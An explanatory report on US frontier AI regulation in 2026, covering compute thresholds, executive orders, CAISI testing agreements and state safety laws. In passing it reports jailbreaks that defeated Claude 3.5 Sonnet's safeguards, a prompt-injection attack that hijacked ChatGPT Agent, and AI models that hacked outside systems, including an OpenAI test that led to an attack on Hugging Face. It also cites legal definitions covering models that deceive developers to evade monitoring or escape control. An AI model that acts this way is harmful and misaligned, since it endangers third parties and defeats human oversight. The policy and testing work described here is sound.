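# Frontier AI regulation in the United States in 2026: what industry leaders have asked Congress and the executive branch to do

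## How federal AI rules are made, and why 2026 brought the question to a head

Frontier AI regulation consists of the rules that governments apply, or are considering applying, to companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The United States has few such federal rules. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no statute written for these models, so federal policy relied on presidential orders, voluntary testing agreements with companies and, for eighteen days in June, an export-control order against a single company. During the year several of the companies asked the federal government for binding law, but they disagreed about how much power it should give the government, especially about whether an official should be able to block a model's release.

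### Which models the rules would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but there is no single agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sorts the definitions in use into three kinds. The first covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, the second covers models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and the third is based on the amount of computation used to train the model. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models.

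The comparison is hard to use in law because it shifts with every major release, and a company wants to know before it pays for a training run whether the resulting model will carry legal duties. Lawmakers have therefore relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take half a million of these chips about a week, or ten thousand of them about a year.

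President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations. A company using more than that to train a model had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that, 10^25.

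Heim and Koessler defend the measure mostly on practical grounds. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms. But they wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention, with safeguards then chosen based on tests of the model itself.

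Compute thresholds have become less reliable for identifying worrying models. Compute behind leading models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so developers would cross a threshold set at ten times today's largest run in about two years. Better algorithms also reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a worrying model can fall below the threshold. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, typically for less than 1% of the compute of its original training, or transfer a large model's abilities to a cheaper one, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. They can also let a model compute for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to this computation. Some lawmakers instead use a company's revenue or spending,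 which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists with compute as the common tests in regulation.

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. The order contains no compute figure. Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly than compute does, but it can't be done until there is a model to test, and outsiders cannot check a classified threshold.

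### Who can issue a rule, and who can undo it

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the President signs, or that two-thirds of each chamber pass over a veto. It binds everyone its text covers, including companies, and stays in force until it expires, Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down.

The President can issue an executive order without Congress. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer written for Congress, an order's legal force comes from either the President's own constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated. Many orders instruct only federal officials, and a President who wants to impose duties on companies generally needs authority from a statute. Biden's 2023 AI order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial mobilization. A President can revoke a predecessor's order,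 as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power.

The Commerce Department issues export-control directives through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. One of its tools is the "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential written notice telling a specific company that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment with customers in China, and that public restrictions have often followed. The letter binds the company that receives it, without a vote in Congress or a public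 comment period. Commerce can withdraw it with another letter. A court can set it aside if the department went beyond what Congress authorized, which is the claim in a lawsuit over the letter Anthropic received in June 2026.

A voluntary agreement, usually between an agency and a company, applies only to the parties that sign it. A company can decline to sign without breaking the law, and the parties can change the agreement whenever both consent.

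The main agreements of this kind are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's staff may evaluate these companies' models before and after release, and the companies may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing those versions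 helps show what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, which testers learn little about when the model refuses their requests.

### From disclosure to limits on pace

Most of the 2026 argument concerns how much power over AI companies Congress should give the government. The weakest requirement is disclosure, a duty to tell regulators or the public what a company is building and how it manages the risks. Biden's rule that companies notify the government of very large training runs is an example. Incident reporting requires a company to disclose when something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights. An outside audit checks whether a company follows the rules or its own safety procedures. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill under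 which a state agency will designate independent organizations to assess frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors.

Mandatory testing goes further because developers cannot decline it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to evaluate models above a compute threshold. But a testing requirement alone still allows a company to release a model after a bad result.

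Blocking authority lets an official stop, delay or reverse a release. The Commerce Department's June letter had this effect on two Anthropic models, although the department acted under export law. Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get an official's approval before it releases a model, much as a utility must get a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it runs a nuclear reactor. Where government has only blocking authority, the company may release the model unless an official objects.

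Limits on the pace of development apply regardless of how any one model performs in a test. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was planning a bill that, according to LaCasse, would ban AI companies from developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pause AI development more broadly.

The stricter forms of regulation almost certainly need a statute. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency takes on a power with major economic effects, and no existing law clearly gives any agency the power to license AI models. That is one reason the companies have taken their requests to Congress as well as the White House.

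### What a federal law would do to state laws

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. Congress can write it into a statute expressly. Courts can also infer it when federal rules are so pervasive that they leave no room for state ones, when nobody can obey both, or when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). A federal rule can act as a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, or as a floor. ChangeLab Solutions gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set stricter water standards but not weaker ones. Preemption of state AI laws has been contentious since at least July 2025, when the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Great American AI Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a California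 Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offers one compromise. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but leave them free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The events of 2026

Policy began to change on April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million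 times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers' models could do the same.

Anthropic chose to hold the model back; no federal AI statute required it. OpenAI also chose how to release a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and did so in tiers. That month both companies gave classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to the Axios article *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. After a separate briefing on models that users had manipulated to bypass their safeguards, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind". The Center for American Progress says Mythos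 triggered the executive order that followed in June.

The main events after that were these:

- June 2: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Around the same time developers published proposals of their own for federal legislation.
- June 12: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
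- July: A test at OpenAI led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It was the best known of several incidents that summer in which AI models hacked outside systems.
- Early August: The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.
- September 9: OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. The next day the news site Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill, prompted largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction.
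- November 3: Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- November 30: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safeguards can keep up. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

The midterm election changes who will write any AI statute. Democrats flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, and an Associated Press estimate gave them about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026) also reported Democratic majorities in both chambers. Democrats take control in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Before the vote, House Democrats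 had been preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power, LaCasse reports, though members of committees that already oversee AI might resist it. Trump keeps his veto, and on these numbers Democrats would need at least 35 Republican votes in the House and up to 13 in the Senate to override it.

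## Voluntary commitments and government testing agreements, 2023 to May 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the executives who pressed Washington for binding rules in 2026, had each told the Senate in 2023 that the most capable models should have to pass safety tests before release. Congress did not act on either request. Over the next three years the federal government relied mostly on companies' promises and voluntary testing agreements, and its main binding rule lasted less than fifteen months.

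### What Altman and Amodei asked for in 2023

Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which rules they would write if they were in charge. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would then audit whether the model met the standards. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that a regulator should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its license, Altman agreed.

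His written statement was more cautious. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, advised the government to "consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Licensing and registration are quite different, since registration may mean only that a company tells the government a model exists. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad technology. Altman told her that he had later, much more powerful systems in mind, and that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency.

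The other two witnesses disagreed about the need for an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought existing regulators could regulate AI, and wanted rules for its use in particular areas, such as elections, rather than for the underlying technology. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before mass release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, and an agency that could recall a product afterward.

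Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on July 25. He based his case on a study Anthropic had conducted with biosecurity experts over the previous six months. It tested whether language models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google and that normally require specialist training. The models of the day could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) extrapolated that there was a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years.

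He asked Congress to require safety tests before release and at regular points during training, and to make developers meet set standards before deploying a model. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, which he wrote "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted mandatory cybersecurity standards for storing models, because a thief who copied one would escape every other rule.

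Amodei acknowledged that the plan had a weakness because the science of testing AI was in its infancy. It was hard to learn everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely, so he asked for research money along with the tests. He proposed that NIST oversee the process. But NIST does not regulate companies, and Amodei did not say who would punish a developer that released a model after it failed the tests.

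### Altman's position in 2025

By his next major Senate appearance, Altman opposed prior approval. On May 8, 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China, the chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He argued that a leading model depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would turn to a better product from elsewhere. He was nervous about standards set too early, but he did not mind a government body adopting ones the industry had already worked out. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed about prior approval.

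Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party held power by then. Altman gave another reason when Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said no, and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works.

So he dropped the license at the center of his 2023 plan but did not oppose all regulation. His view of mandatory testing is less clear. According to Lima-Strong's summary of the hearing, he said it would be disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. A company can support mandatory testing and still oppose requiring government approval.

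### The White House commitments

While the Senate held hearings, the Biden administration negotiated directly with the companies. On July 21, 2023, it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

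There were eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Four of them anticipate much of what lawmakers later tried to write into statutes:

- Companies would red-team major new models, using outside experts as well as their own staff. The tests would cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself.
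- They would share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
- They would protect unreleased model weights, limit access to employees who needed it, and set up programs to detect insider threats.
- They would publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests it had undergone.

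The companies also promised to pay outsiders for finding flaws, to mark AI-generated audio and images, to study risks to society such as discrimination, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 or the other models the public was already using. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, presumably because several of the new signatories had models far less capable than the industry's best.

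The commitments were unenforceable. They carried no penalties, and the White House created no body to monitor them. Some called for outside oversight, but *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and no such federal regulations have yet done so.

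### How far the companies kept their promises

To check this, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and scored all sixteen companies on them. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 items and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

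The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

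Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a program to detect insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated content, in large part because companies that make no audio or image models received full credit.

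A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. Some commitments were also too vague to score with confidence, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because companies that already tested their models would have scored well without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as evidence and require companies to publish it, for example in a report six months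 after signing.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden turned part of this into a legal duty on October 30, 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under Section 4.2, companies had to report as soon as they planned such a training run, and had to say who owned and held the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

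The rule relied on the Defense Production Act. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2023), the reporting rules for computing clusters also relied on that act, while separate rules for cloud providers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry, so it suited a reporting duty reasonably well. It would have been a much weaker legal basis for a licensing scheme, which the order did not attempt.

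The order was more tentative about open-weight models. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), publishing a model's weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, including the risk that users remove the model's safeguards. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the President recommendations.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The revocation did not affect the voluntary commitments. Some of the revoked order's tasks reappeared in Trump's June 2026 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

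### The 2024 Senate bill for an AI Safety Review Office

A statute would have been harder to undo. On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It used Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations and covered both general-purpose models and models built for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking, if people in the United States could use them.

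The office would design a standard evaluation, limited to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The evaluation would compare each model against a baseline of the harm a person could do without access to such a model. The developer would run the evaluation and submit the results with notice that it planned to release the model. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The developer could then fix the problem and ask for another review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to decide.

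Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill authorized $50 million for the office. It also ordered cybersecurity standards for developers and required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers.

The bill is an early example of blocking authority, as opposed to licensing. The office did not have to review every model, and a developer needed no certificate before a release. The text does not expressly forbid a release during a review, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. The bill covered the publication of open weights, which the office could not reverse once people had downloaded them, so for those models it would have mattered a great deal whether the review finished before the release.

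The office could not have required tests for a model's ability to escape human control, a risk Altman and Amodei had both raised in 2023. The bill also defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have used a dangerous model internally, to write code or do AI research, without triggering a review. The sponsors introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

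### Testing agreements with the government

The testing arrangement that lasted began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda were not legally binding, so the institute could not go to court if a company withheld a model.

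The institute and its British counterpart published the results of two joint tests in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both models were already on the market. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in most cases it gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. In the December test, o1 solved 45% of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models tested had solved. The best of those other models solved 35% of the set. The two institutes had limited time and presented their findings as preliminary, so the tests may have missed some of what the models could do.

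The testing continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is roughly how voluntary testing should work, but the flaws were specific and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix them. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if testers found a danger that only a long delay could remove.

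The agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI extended the arrangement to most of the leading American developers. Meta was not among the companies named. NIST said in the announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently", but evidently not always, supply versions of their models without full safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret information about weapons or hacking that they could not show a company's staff. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

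The government can use what it learns to tell a company what to fix, share findings among agencies, and compare American models with foreign ones. NIST's announcement mentions no power to delay or stop a release. It also mentions no minimum period of access before release, and a few days with a model allow much less testing than a few weeks. The announcement doesn't list the 40 evaluations or give their results, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI found a serious problem or what the company did next. OpenAI later asked Congress to make CAISI's testing mandatory.

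## State frontier safety laws and the federal attempts to override them

While federal testing remained voluntary, three states passed laws that bind the largest AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Most federal proposals in 2026 would copy parts of these laws, override them, or both.

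### What the three laws have in common

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a modified version of a covered model is still covered.

Every frontier developer has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to large developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack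 or a crime such as theft or murder that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

The framework must cover how the company decides a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles models that only its own staff use. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents, though not consistently, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 made publication compulsory and lets the state penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, which nobody could do under the White House commitments.

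Each developer still writes its own framework. None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must meet, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments to the report and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The Romney bill of 2024 would not have covered internal use, but it would have let an official prohibit a release because a model is dangerous, which none of the three laws does.

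Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a theft that hurt nobody, which is a serious gap given Amodei's 2023 warning about stolen models.

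Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. A company as big as Google would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

### Where they differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
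| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
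| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill. It required audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement after months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), the state's new office can still write regulations, which California's agency cannot, and it may consider further reporting requirements without another statute.

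Large developers must also file a statement of their main owners with the New York office before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to registration than to the license Altman wanted in 2023, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois lawmakers took most of SB 315 from the other two laws. The 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement come from New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists three features as distinctive: the audit, stronger internal reporting for whistleblowers, and a ban on local AI regulation. But California already requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. It also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage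 catastrophic risk, although the Illinois ban covers all local regulation of frontier models.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the requirement that a large developer hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

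SB 315 also makes two smaller additions. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and the state must accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of the whole act. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reporting, and let their agencies decide whether to offer it.

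Under SB 315, the auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit every year, so the law gives the public better evidence that developers keep their promises than that their models are safe.

### Massachusetts, California and independent testing

The Massachusetts Senate tried to go further on July 24, 2026, when it passed an economic development package with AI rules attached (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require leading developers to submit their models to independent evaluators at least every 120 days, in addition to an annual compliance review. The evaluators would look for catastrophic risks and wouldn't have to rely on the developer's own guidelines. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development,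 according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed different versions of the Massachusetts AI safety bill. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that Anthropic's preferred text included repeated independent testing, public reports on the findings, and lawsuits by the state attorney general. The version OpenAI endorsed had none of these. Axios gave the testing interval as six months, perhaps from an earlier draft. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

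Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The comparison fairly reflects the difference in work, since testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far more expertise than checking a company's paperwork. The warning about delay is harder to assess, because a review every four months with no power to halt development would not necessarily delay a release but could occupy the staff who prepare one.

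Munis (2026) had reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing competing bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for disasters. The companies were closer on SB 315. According to the NYU Stern center, neither joined the technology industry's fierce lobbying campaign against it.

The Massachusetts rules may still fail. The state House passed its version of the package 148 to 2 on July 8, without any frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the texts since July 30. They still had not agreed in early December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Any bill not finished when the session ends on January 5, 2027, expires. In November, House Majority Leader Michael Moran said he didn't expect lawmakers to finish every bill still in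 negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to agree to them.

OpenAI supported two California bills to strengthen outside checks on AI, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. It was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Newsom signed both bills, LaCasse reports. OpenAI's positions are compatible because a state can decide who is qualified to examine a model without requiring an examination every 120 days.

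### One national rule or many state ones

Developers generally train one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting terms for everyone. Massachusetts has about 2% of the US population, and people elsewhere have no vote on what its legislature requires. States also lack the federal government's expertise and access to classified information. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues that states should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing matching laws until Congress acts. CAISI's classified testing supports his case for federal review, because a state evaluator may be unable to judge whether a model's help with a weapon is dangerous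 if the necessary information is secret.

The Trump administration puts more weight on cost. The Attorney General's memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the President's warning about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which it says is especially hard on start-ups. This argument is fairly weak for frontier safety laws, because start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the main duties and the three laws share most of their wording. The patchwork is more of a problem for AI rules in general. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes varied state laws on chatbots, children and high-risk uses. Connecticut also now has its own law that covers frontier developers.

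The case for state authority starts with Congress's failure to pass a frontier safety law. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the President had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. If Congress overrode the states without adopting safety rules of its own, it would remove the binding rules that exist. State statutes are also harder to undo than presidential orders, as Biden's short-lived reporting rule showed. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard.

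States can also improve on each other's work. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and Illinois adopted an audit requirement after New York had dropped one. A national law that barred further state rules would end this, and Congress might take years to correct a mistake in it.

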